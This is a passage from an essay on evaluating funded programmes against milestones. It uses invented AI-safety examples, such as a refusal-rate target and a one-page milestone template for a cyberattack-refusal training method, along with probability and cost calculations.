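The funder can estimate u by checking how often the milestone occurs without the programme. If the milestone is a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests, the funder can run the same test on recent models built without the technique. If half of them also pass, u is around 50%. For a policy, the funder can count how many companies were already doing what the policy asks. Either figure may be too low once money depends on the result, because teams will look for easier ways to reach the target.

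If a second milestone had the same rates as the first and were independent of it, reaching both would raise the estimate to 39%. But scores on two benchmarks that test nearly the same thing tend to rise together, so the funder would learn little more from the second.

A good confirming study is much more informative. Suppose 80% of working programmes pass it and only 10% of useless ones do. A programme that had reached its milestone would then have a 76% chance of working if it passed the study and an 8% chance if it failed.

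This difference can justify paying for the study. Suppose an extension costs $1 million and a working programme returns $3 million in benefits. Extending all 56 successful programmes would cost $56 million and return $48 million. If the funder extends only those that pass the study, it pays for about 13 working programmes and four useless ones, for a net gain of $21.6 million before the cost of the studies. The studies are worth up to about $386,000 per programme.

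The example leaves out programmes that do harm. The heart drugs tested in CAST would have reached their milestone easily, so a funder should also consider how a programme could reach its milestone and still make matters worse.

### A template for a milestone

A funder and a grantee can agree on the main points in a single page before the funder pays any money. The example below, also invented, is for a training method meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The milestone is a 95% refusal rate on a standard test.

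The study in the example should be large enough to find about 200 confirmed cases of misuse among users on the old safeguard. If the cases are independent, a method that does nothing would then pass about 15% of the time, and one that works as predicted about 99%.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal route | How reaching the milestone should reduce harm | The model refuses real attackers as well as test prompts, and few attackers have an equally good model to turn to |
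| Predicted effect | The size of the change in a named outcome, and the comparison | 30% fewer confirmed cases of help with cyberattacks than among a random half of users who keep the old safeguard |
| Confirming measure | Who will measure the outcome, and how | Outside reviewers check equal random samples of conversations from both halves, without knowing which safeguard applied |
| Date | When the study starts, when the result is due, and what happens if it is late | The study starts before the developer relies on the method; the result is due six months later; no result counts as a failure |
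| Result that would end support | The threshold, and who acts on it | If the fall is less than 10%, an outside panel cancels the final instalment and the developer stops citing the method as a reason to release models |
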